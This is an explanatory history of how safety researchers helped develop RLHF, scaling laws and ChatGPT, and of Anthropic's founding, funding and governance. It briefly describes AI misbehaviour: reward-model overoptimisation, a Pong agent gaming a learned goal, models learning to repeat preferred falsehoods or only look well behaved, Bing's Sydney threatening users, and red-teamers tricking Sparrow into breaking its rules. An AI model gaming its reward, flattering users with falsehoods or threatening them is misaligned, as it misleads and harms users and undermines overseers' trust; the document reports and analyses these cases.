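When Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, Amodei and Christiano were already working there on a way to train AI systems with human judgements. Over the next five years, researchers whose fear of AI had partly drawn them into the field helped to build the training method, the large language models and the chatbot behind the present boom. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text.

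Ngo's *What just happened?* gives the fullest inside account, and much of it comes from memory. He worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020, before it released a large language model, and joined OpenAI in 2021, after Amodei and Christiano had left. Some of his account of the years between is second-hand.

### How RLHF works

A model that has only learned to predict text does not necessarily do what its user asks. If someone types a question, the likeliest next line on the internet may be another question. RLHF corrects this in four steps:

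1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The first model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

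Suppose that someone asks whether it is safe to eat raw kidney beans. Answer A says that they are poisonous until boiled. Answer B says that beans are full of protein. Ten people compare the two, and eight prefer A. The reward model turns its scores, *r*, into a prediction:

chance that a person prefers A = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

If both answers score 0, the prediction is 50%. To predict 80%, the reward model has to score A about 1.39 higher than B (the natural logarithm of 4). Only the difference matters, so B can stay at 0.

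Suppose the first model gives answer A 30% of the time and B 70%. Training on the score alone would push it towards giving A every time. That is harmless in the beans example but risky in general, because the reward model only roughly matches human judgement, and too much training on its scores will produce answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the first model. If the penalty has weight *β*, the best possible model multiplies the first model's chance of giving each answer by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. When *β* is 1, A gets 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and B keeps 0.7, so the model gives A 63% of the time. When *β* is 0.5, A gets 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, so the model gives A 87% of the time.

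The method trains a model to produce what people prefer, which may not be true. If eight people in ten had preferred a confident falsehood, the same training would have made the model repeat it.

### The backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with modern neural networks. OpenAI and DeepMind worked on it jointly, and its authors included Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Christiano had thought of simulating the human feedback with a program, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

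Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. The AI agents learned from these choices and never saw the true score for their task. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that could see the score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents improved at most of the seven games and matched or beat ordinary training at some, but they never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy for a person to recognise but hard to reward with a formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

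The safety reason for this work was close to MIRI's argument that any written goal leaves out some of what people value. Christiano and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems* on this point and proposed letting people show what they wanted by choosing between examples of an agent's behavior. They found that a goal learned this way could also be incomplete. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made early in training, an agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the ball in play indefinitely.

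Christiano did not think that RLHF would solve alignment. He expected it to run into trouble once AI systems did work that people could not evaluate, so he wanted to build on it with methods in which AI helps people to judge. He proposed iterated amplification, in which a person working with AI assistants trains a better assistant, then repeats the process with the new one. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine learning researchers had thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. The 2017 experiments showed that they were not, since an Atari experiment needed about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing.

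### Scaling laws and GPT-3

Christiano wanted to move on to language, where people can express complicated wishes. An early attempt in 2017 with Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, did not look promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was more convinced that language was the right place to study alignment. He favoured a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models. The team finished its first project the following year.

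These experiments needed models that could follow an instruction. In a passage Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Irving recalls that the team struggled with this for a while and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

Amodei used that to argue for larger models. Radford and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been the main people behind GPT-1, the company's first model of this type. Amodei pushed for the much larger GPT-2 and then GPT-3. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo believes Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Ngo, who had not yet joined OpenAI, understands that Irving supported the strategy and Christiano opposed it inside the company. He says Christiano told him directly that he had not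 supported scaling up GPT-2.

In January 2020 Amodei's team published its work on scaling laws. The researchers had trained language models of many sizes and found that their prediction error fell smoothly with more computation, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For computation, the relationship was roughly

error ∝ (computation)^−0.05

so ten times as much computation multiplied the error by about 0.89, a cut of 11%. That is a small return on a tenfold increase, but it was predictable over a huge range. A company could estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it. GPT-3 followed a few months later, with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Ngo reports that Amodei led the effort to train it on 10,000 graphics processors.

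Amodei was right that researchers could learn more about alignment from capable models. But the same argument would always support building the next model. GPT-3 allowed better experiments than GPT-2, and its successor would allow better ones still.

Ngo also accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper, which alerted other researchers to what larger models could do. He withdrew the charge because of hearsay from two readers who replied to *What just happened?*. One said OpenAI had kept the work unpublished for about six months, and the other had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

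### InstructGPT

Irving moved to DeepMind, and Christiano took over his team. Amodei left at the end of 2020 with the colleagues who founded Anthropic, and Christiano left soon afterwards to return to theory. By then his team had refined RLHF on summarising text until it seemed ready for use in products. Yudkowsky liked the paper on this work because the researchers realised that the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and measured when this happened.

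Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who had come from DeepMind, led the project that applied RLHF to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT. They argued that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that a larger model would not necessarily be better at the second. They hired 40 contractors and used three sets of requests, most of them from OpenAI's customers:

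| Stage | Requests | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13,000 | Wrote good answers |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing; the reward model gave the scores |

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to behave. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the request, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when told to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased.

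The larger model in the best-known comparison was plain GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. Ngo mistakenly adds in brackets that it had been through supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage in the table. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

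Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. They did not claim to have given it human values. Training a model on these preferences was a sensible first step in alignment, and it was also what a company with paying customers would want.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, worked mainly on reinforcement learning. By 2021 his team was teaching GPT-3 to use the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave the model a text-only browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save quotations, and it then wrote an answer with references to the sources it had collected.

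The model learned from about 6,000 examples of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The best version generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answer on Reddit 69% of the time.

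The references had a safety purpose. They let people check an answer to a difficult question against quotations, which was quicker than researching the subject. This was a modest version of what Christiano and Irving wanted, a way for people to judge work they could not easily have done themselves. In their acknowledgements, Nakano and colleagues credited Christiano and Beth Barnes, a safety researcher who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, with suggesting the project. They credited Amodei with suggesting work on factual errors.

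Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment. But a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, replying to Ngo, recalled telling the people involved that the approach was obviously not a good way to reduce the danger.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo understands from colleagues that it inherited much of WebGPT's code, and says that a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training from human feedback, and OpenAI dropped the unreliable browser. Christiano also thought that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. A report by the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

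Ngo doesn't clearly remember whether or how the team defended the launch on safety grounds. He expects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't.

### Irving at DeepMind

The likeliest competitor was DeepMind, where another chatbot was coming from one of OpenAI's former safety researchers.

Legg read LessWrong early on and gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. According to Ngo, Legg set up both a technical safety team and a secretive group that tried to build AGI. Some colleagues nicknamed the secretive group the "danger team". It trained agents in virtual worlds. One of these worlds, Gaia, was a huge game in which agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another. Ngo does not think anything came of it. Most of DeepMind's senior researchers expected new algorithms to matter more than model size, and they paid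 little attention to GPT-2.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thought language models were limited because they had no contact with the physical world. Irving answered that people do have such contact, and have written down much of what they learned from it. Mallaby credits him with swinging opinion at DeepMind toward language models. Irving knew that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but he couldn't say so.

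In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae, a DeepMind researcher, began work on Gopher, the company's first large language model, which eventually had 280 billion parameters. Others took over the scaling, and Irving led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF and presented in 2022. Its developers gave it a list of rules, such as not pretending to be human, and asked people to trick it into breaking them, which they did 8% of the time. Hassabis had expected the project to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF. According to *What just happened?*, Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

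Ngo recalls two safety arguments for this work at DeepMind. One was Amodei's argument that good safety research needs large models. The other was that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn everything by trial and error. He finds the second hard to believe from people who then added reinforcement learning to their language models.

That is a little unfair, because a model that begins with human writing and then learns which answers people like is very different from an agent that learns by hunting other agents. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced AI, told Ngo that the language model route had probably helped in several ways, for instance because models often write out their reasoning in words that people can read. But the route did not avoid the danger for long, because once companies had good language models, they used reinforcement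 learning to turn them into agents.

### Were these people effective altruists?

| Project | Main leaders | Connection to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences, 2017 | Christiano | Close. He advised Open Philanthropy |
| Scaling laws and GPT-3, 2020 | Amodei | Close. He also advised Open Philanthropy |
| WebGPT, 2021 | Schulman's team | Schulman had no known tie, but Christiano helped to suggest the project |
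| Gopher, 2021 | Irving and Rae | No known tie. Irving was mainly interested in safety |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Lowe and Leike | Looser. Leike had held a short fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute |
| Sparrow, 2022 | Irving | No known tie |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Schulman's team | No known tie |

Christiano was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (Filan, 2021). He and Amodei were both important early on and had close ties to the movement's main funder. But many more of the leaders were concerned about AI safety than were effective altruists, and Radford and Sutskever had started the GPT series without any help from the movement.

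### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

Christiano published his defence of RLHF about two months after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Habryka replied that he was very confused by this, since RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

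In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, spoke directly to the public, and showed people how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Habryka doubted this because he thought it would have been much harder to write training examples that gave developers the same control, especially over what a chatbot must not say.

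There are several pieces of evidence, and none of them is a clean test.

- Ouyang and colleagues reported that people chose InstructGPT over a baseline 73% of the time. The baseline appears to be the model that had learned by imitation alone, which would mean that the later stages helped a good deal.
- Nakano and colleagues compared the methods directly in WebGPT. People preferred the model with reinforcement learning to the one that only imitated 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Picking the best of 64 answers with the reward model raised this to 68%, without any reinforcement learning.
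- In the weeks before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's main text model learned by imitating answers that people had rated highly. Its successor used full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. But as a commenter pointed out under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the older model had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison leaves out much of what RLHF contributes.
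- Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, which called itself Sydney and sometimes insulted or threatened users. Habryka took it as a sample of what a company gets without RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and some users were deliberately provoking it through its search results. Ngo repeats the guess as a fact.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as RLHF. If it means only the final stage of reinforcement learning, Christiano is probably right that its effect was modest. If it also includes collecting people's preferences and training a reward model on them, it made a large difference, and Habryka was right that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. A company also cares about the worst things its chatbot says, which average ratings can miss. Hassabis, who was running a competitor, came to think RLHF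 was necessary.

### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano's other defence was that companies would soon have developed RLHF on their own. He thought that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and liked to make useful things, would obviously have tried it or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety and might have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up the business. As evidence, he wanted to see a company adopt RLHF without any influence from Christiano's circle.

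The leading AI companies in 2022 had all got RLHF through the same group of researchers. OpenAI's work on it came from Christiano and Irving's team, Anthropic's founders had worked with them, and Irving brought the method to DeepMind's language models. This does not show that RLHF depended on them. The 2017 paper cites a long line of earlier research in which programs learned from human ratings, and anyone with a model like GPT-3 would have had a strong reason to make it follow instructions. It is more likely that they made RLHF arrive sooner than that nobody else would have used it.

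One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no harm but also had no safety benefit. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters a lot. That is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

Harbryka and Christiano both tried to estimate the harm. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka said 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards AGI and feared a race between Microsoft and Google. They made these guesses in early 2023, before most of the boom. In a footnote added to his post long afterwards, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and language models from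 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period. A 0.3% speedup over four years would be about four days.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that RLHF was useful even if it was not a complete solution, because researchers should fix the problems they can see and then study what remains. He thought it was hard to interest engineers in a subtle failure of RLHF if nobody had tried RLHF. He also argued that debate and similar methods need the same ingredients, and that people who have never put an idea into practice are bad at judging which ideas are practical. Marks agreed, saying that if researchers had gone straight to debate, they could not have told whether debate itself was helping or only the human ratings it relied on.

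Some critics also worried that RLHF would hide problems by teaching models to look well behaved. Christiano answered that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes, and that researchers who wanted to study those problems could still train models without RLHF.

But he also gave a good argument that his work on RLHF came too early. He had expected the more advanced methods to start working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about 100 times larger than he expected. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. Ngo goes further and says that, to a first approximation, the more principled methods never came. He knows of only two serious attempts at them inside OpenAI, and neither got very far.

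Christiano thought that critics had picked the wrong target, and that the best case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models. That criticism applies mainly to Amodei and Irving. Ngo instead blames Christiano for lending his reputation to a strategy he partly opposed, by working at OpenAI and never criticising it in public. Ngo admits that he did no better when he worked there himself.

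### The overhang argument

Another reason Christiano thought faster progress was not so bad was that it would reduce any overhang, meaning a stock of unused resources that could suddenly make AI much more capable. For instance, if computers are plentiful but nobody spends much on training AI, someone may one day spend 1,000 times as much and get a far stronger system with little warning. He argued that progress now uses up the stock and makes later progress slower. He expected most useful safety work to happen when AI was close to being dangerous, so he wanted that period to last as long as possible.

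Suppose the largest training run costs $10 million today and companies will eventually pay $10 billion for one. If spending rises steadily over six years, it grows about 3.2-fold each year. Now suppose safety researchers delay the start of this rise by four years. If companies rush to reach $10 billion by the original date, spending has to grow about 32-fold each year, and the delay makes things more dangerous. The delay helps if the rise still takes six years and finishes four years later.

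The argument therefore depends on some reason to think that a late start will lead to a rush. The most plausible reason is that computer chips improve whether or not anyone uses them for AI. But developers also have to build data centres, hire people and learn how to train large models, which takes time whenever they begin.

The overhang argument also holds only if the limit on hardware stays fixed, but after ChatGPT companies built chips and data centres on a scale that hardly anyone had planned in 2022. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of the growth in US output in the first nine months of 2025. Altman had told him that faster progress would reduce the danger of a hardware overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the hardware, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman might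 also have changed his mind, but he could not consistently have believed at the same time that spare computing power was a danger and that the world urgently needed more of it.

Ngo complains more broadly that people used the argument to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Some defended faster research by saying that hardware would limit progress later, and others defended more investment by saying that something else would limit it. If safety advocates speed up everything AI progress depends on, nothing is left to slow it down at the end.

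One commenter replied to Ngo by defending a narrower version of the argument. The commenter wrote that everyone had always agreed faster progress would bring powerful AI sooner, and that the question was how many months people would have with AI that was nearly dangerous. An AI that started improving its own software when there were fewer chips would improve more slowly, the commenter argued, so reaching that point early could still help. The commenter accepted that impressive products could weaken the argument by attracting more investment in hardware. Another commenter thought the timing had turned out about as badly as possible, because AI might begin to improve itself just when the supply of chips was growing fastest.

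Few of the people in that discussion defended the argument as safety researchers had used it. Marks, who otherwise defended Christiano's decisions, called it "bad or half-baked in retrospect". A commenter who had once found it extremely convincing now thought that if the boom had come four years later, better chips would not have made it go much faster. The argument is strongest on public awareness. Language models had improved a great deal before most people noticed, and the shock would have been bigger if people had noticed later. But a demonstration could have made the public aware of the progress, and OpenAI instead released a product that set off a race.

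## How did effective altruist people and money help to start Anthropic?

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with five colleagues early the next year. Dario had pushed for GPT-3 harder than almost anyone, and the new company planned to build more large language models like it. The founders wanted to decide for themselves how to develop and release them.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

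*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the group left OpenAI mainly because it thought the company's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario played a part.

The journalist Karen Hao's account suggests how these reasons were connected. Dario had argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that its lead would give it time to make them safe. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers as a commercial product, and Dario apparently felt that Altman had misled him. He and others complained to individual board members that Altman had settled the decisions about GPT-3 and a deal with Microsoft in advance, while letting opponents believe they still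 had a say. According to people around them, the Amodeis called this "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

A plan to build first and release later works only if the people following it control the release, so the quarrel over trust was also about safety. Hao thinks it was also about power, because Dario wanted to develop AI according to his own values. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 considers Hao an unreliable source on the company, but did not say which parts of this account were wrong.

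The founders were also in a hurry. One person who left told Hao, "we're on a clock". Dario first raised the idea of leaving with Jared Kaplan, a friend from graduate school who had led the work on scaling laws. That work implied that each new generation of models would cost far more than the last, so a new company that waited might never catch up.

Others soon followed the seven founders. AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reports that at least nine people joined the Amodeis, while Vox reports about 15.

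### The first $124 million

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Tallinn led the round, which was the company's first large one, and Moskovitz took part. Both were among the main donors to AI safety. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, the investor James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. The company did not publish how much each investor put in, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the money came from effective altruists.

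People who were involved disagree about how much Anthropic needed effective altruists and their money. Anj Midha, an early backer, recalled introducing the founders to 22 venture capital firms, and 21 said no. According to Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic*, a summary of an interview with Midha, most of the firms asked what GPT-3 was, and the founders lowered their fundraising target from $500 million to $100 million.

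Tallinn, by contrast, says the founders would certainly have raised as much without him, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they chose investors like him to keep venture capitalists' interest in profit from shaping their early strategy. He accepts that having investors who cared about safety may have helped them recruit.

Both men have a stake in their accounts. Midha's makes the few who said yes look good, and Tallinn was answering people who blamed him for helping to start an AI company. Tallinn pointed out that venture capital had funded several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. But the best known of these, such as Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, started after ChatGPT had changed investors' minds. In early 2021 few wealthy people expected AGI soon enough to fund work on it, and many of those who did had come to the idea through effective altruism or Yudkowsky's circle.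 If Midha's figures are even roughly right, Tallinn's "certainly" is too strong.

### Bankman-Fried's $500 million

In April 2022, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million in a second, much larger round. It had roughly 40 employees at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried led the round. Two of his closest colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

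Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic through its subsidiary Clifton Bay, according to Unchained. That was 86% of the funding round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had announced up to then. Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist in business, so by this measure the movement's members supplied most of Anthropic's early money. But FTX bought the shares as an investment, and they had no voting rights.

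FTX collapsed that November, and its stake went to the people managing the bankruptcy. In March 2024 they agreed to sell two-thirds of it, 29.5 million shares, for $884 million. The largest of the 24 buyers listed in the court papers was ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, which took $500 million worth. The trading firm Jane Street took $100 million worth, as The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* reported. The price was about $30 a share, and FTX had paid about $11. Bankman-Fried had promised to give his fortune away, but the profit went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

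### Amazon and Google

In 2023 Anthropic turned to ordinary investors and large technology companies. According to Anthropic's announcement, the venture capital firm Spark Capital led the third funding round, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board. Amazon and Google then invested more than any donor to AI safety could.

| Investor | Amount | Share | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, 2021 | $124 million | The whole first round; individual sums unpublished | Their contract included an early version of the Trust described below |
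| FTX, 2022 | $500 million | 86% of the second round and about 8% of the company | No votes |
| Amazon, 2023–24 | $4 billion | Under 15% of the company | No votes |
| Google, 2023 | Up to $2 billion | Under 15% of the company | No votes |

Amazon's $4 billion was nearly six times the first two rounds combined. By 2026 Amazon had committed up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on Anthropic reaching certain milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

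Amazon and Google could not elect directors, but an investor without votes can still have influence, especially if it also supplies the computers. In an online discussion of Anthropic's governance, one participant doubted that either company would invest billions if Anthropic might stop work for months or years, making the investment worthless. Another replied that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything. Effective altruists' money mattered most in the first two years, when Anthropic had no product to sell.

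### The first employees

According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many were effective altruists. The company had a safety team before it had a product. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation, encouraged engineers to apply. A defender of 80,000 Hours notes that most of the Anthropic jobs it lists have at least some connection with safety.

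Some recruits joined with their own conditions for staying. The employee who disputed Hao's account had privately listed events that would be grounds for resigning, including a severe or deliberate breach of the company's safety policy. The employee also resolved not to stay or keep quiet because of pay or donations already pledged. Anthropic gained skilled staff who might not have worked for an ordinary technology company, but these recruits could also have embarrassed its leaders by resigning.

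Anthropic's staff have since played down the connection. Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to MacAskill, told *Wired* in 2025 that she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". A forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, sets this remark beside the family ties between the company and the movement. Askell's description may fit the much larger company of 2025, but it does not fit the early Anthropic, which Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried funded.

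### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders had seen a chief executive outmanoeuvre people who disagreed with him, and they wanted someone other than shareholders to have power over Anthropic's board. They first registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company may weigh the public interest against profit, but the law gives the public no way to remove them if they don't. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the body meant to address this problem. An early version of the trust was in the 2021 investment documents, so the first investors knew they would eventually lose control of the board.

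The Trust has five seats for trustees, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. It owns a special class of shares, worth almost nothing, that let it appoint and remove directors. It would appoint one of the board's five directors at first, then two, and within four years three, a majority. The trustees choose directors but do not run the company. They are meant to choose people who will give proper weight to the danger if, for example, Anthropic has to decide whether to delay a risky model.

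Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year of interviews. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but they must first consult the directors and the chief executive. Trustees can ask the company for information, which it can refuse to give in some cases, such as to protect customers' secrets. Three of the lawyers who designed the arrangement describe these terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023).

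All five of the first trustees had some connection with effective altruism or its funders:

| Trustee | Position in 2023 | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Had worked at GiveWell |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Effective Ventures was the parent body of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which he later ran |
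| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Had advised Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | GiveWell had recommended its programmes |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | Had founded a research centre at Georgetown University with Open Philanthropy's money |

Robinson had the closest tie to effective altruism, because he ran one of the movement's organisations. Bahl and Matheny had led projects that effective altruists liked and funded, but that does not make them effective altruists.

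The weak point is a clause the lawyers call a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The necessary majority grows over time, but Anthropic did not publish the figure. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that the threat of such a change alone could stop the trustees from doing anything shareholders disliked. He thought Anthropic would have published the agreement if the details made it look good.

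Anthropic's general counsel told *Time* in 2024 that the shares held by FTX, Amazon and Google did not count towards that majority. This protected the Trust from the biggest investors, but it also gave the remaining voters more weight, and Anthropic had not said who they were.

The trustees who knew the most about AI safety soon left. Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. In May 2024 the Trust appointed its first director to Anthropic's board, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Muehlhauser, the board's only director from Open Philanthropy, left at the same time.

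The Trust eventually got its majority, and by October 2026 it controlled four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). But one of the four was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Two of the shareholders' directors were the Amodeis, and Dario, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie.

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also gave its founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters outside the Trust's own appointments, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Earlier that year, Shah was the only one of the first five trustees still serving.

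### Why build the thing you fear?

The founders believed that other companies would build powerful AI whether or not they did. Based on that belief, they gave two arguments that a company devoted to safety had to be at the frontier, meaning among the companies with the most capable models.

The first was the argument Dario had made at OpenAI, that good safety research needs highly capable models. According to Vox, the company reasons that tests on the fifth most powerful model would do little to reduce the risk. Frontier models are extremely expensive, so the company also needs customers.

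The second was about influence. Dario hoped for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic would show that careful development could also be profitable, and its competitors would copy its precautions to keep their customers and staff. He also hoped governments would later make those precautions law. Competitors have little reason to copy a failing company. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

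Both arguments support staying close to the frontier, but neither requires Anthropic to be the first to show the public what AI can do. Its leaders acted on that difference in 2022. They had trained a version of Claude by the spring and built a working chatbot that summer. Some of the company's 50 or so employees worried that releasing it would make competitors rush out their own with less testing, and Dario held it back. The race they had feared began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Asked about the decision two years later, Dario said, "I suspect it was the right thing to do" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First*).

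The delay in releasing Claude is good evidence that the founders meant what they said, since it gave OpenAI an enormous advantage. Once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow anyone down. Anthropic tested Claude with a few business partners and launched it in March 2023.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

In 2025 a critic within the AI safety community argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted all along as "moderate accelerationists". The critic said they had sped up AI twice, first by scaling GPT at OpenAI and then by starting another competitor, and had justified it each time by appealing to safety. One reader thought the label misleading because it described the researchers' conduct rather than their aims.

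Much of the argument was about whether someone else would have done the same. The critic drew on Hao's reporting that Google's leaders did not put its full resources behind one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, even though its head of research had urged them to. Chinese companies also held back until ChatGPT showed there was a market. If so, the founders were wrong to think progress would have been just as fast without them.

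The critic also said that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind, and that the Amodeis founded Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI. Both times, according to the critic, people worried about safety supplied early money and staff, and the new company came to depend on a technology giant.

After ChatGPT's release, Anthropic competed openly. A pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023 described a future model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company expected to need about 10²⁵ FLOP to train it and to spend $1 billion over 18 months. That July, Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers came to prefer.

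The critic conceded that none of these products was a major advance on competitors' products, that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI, and that the post was not a balanced analysis. The evidence from Google and China also counts much more against the founders' work at OpenAI than against Anthropic, which launched its first product after the race had started.

The employee with the private list replied that many of the post's factual claims were wrong, but did not go through them. Another reader made a more general defence, arguing that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the people who build it will be those who worry least, and the world may gain only a short delay. The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay would be and how much the worried people could change from inside the companies building AI.

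### What did Anthropic tell its early backers?

Some of the anger at Anthropic comes from people who thought it had promised not to advance the frontier. Moskovitz was apparently one of them. One person told several Anthropic employees that Moskovitz had sincerely believed the company had an explicit policy against doing so. Some of the employees replied that this had never been a commitment, only a description of what the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier.

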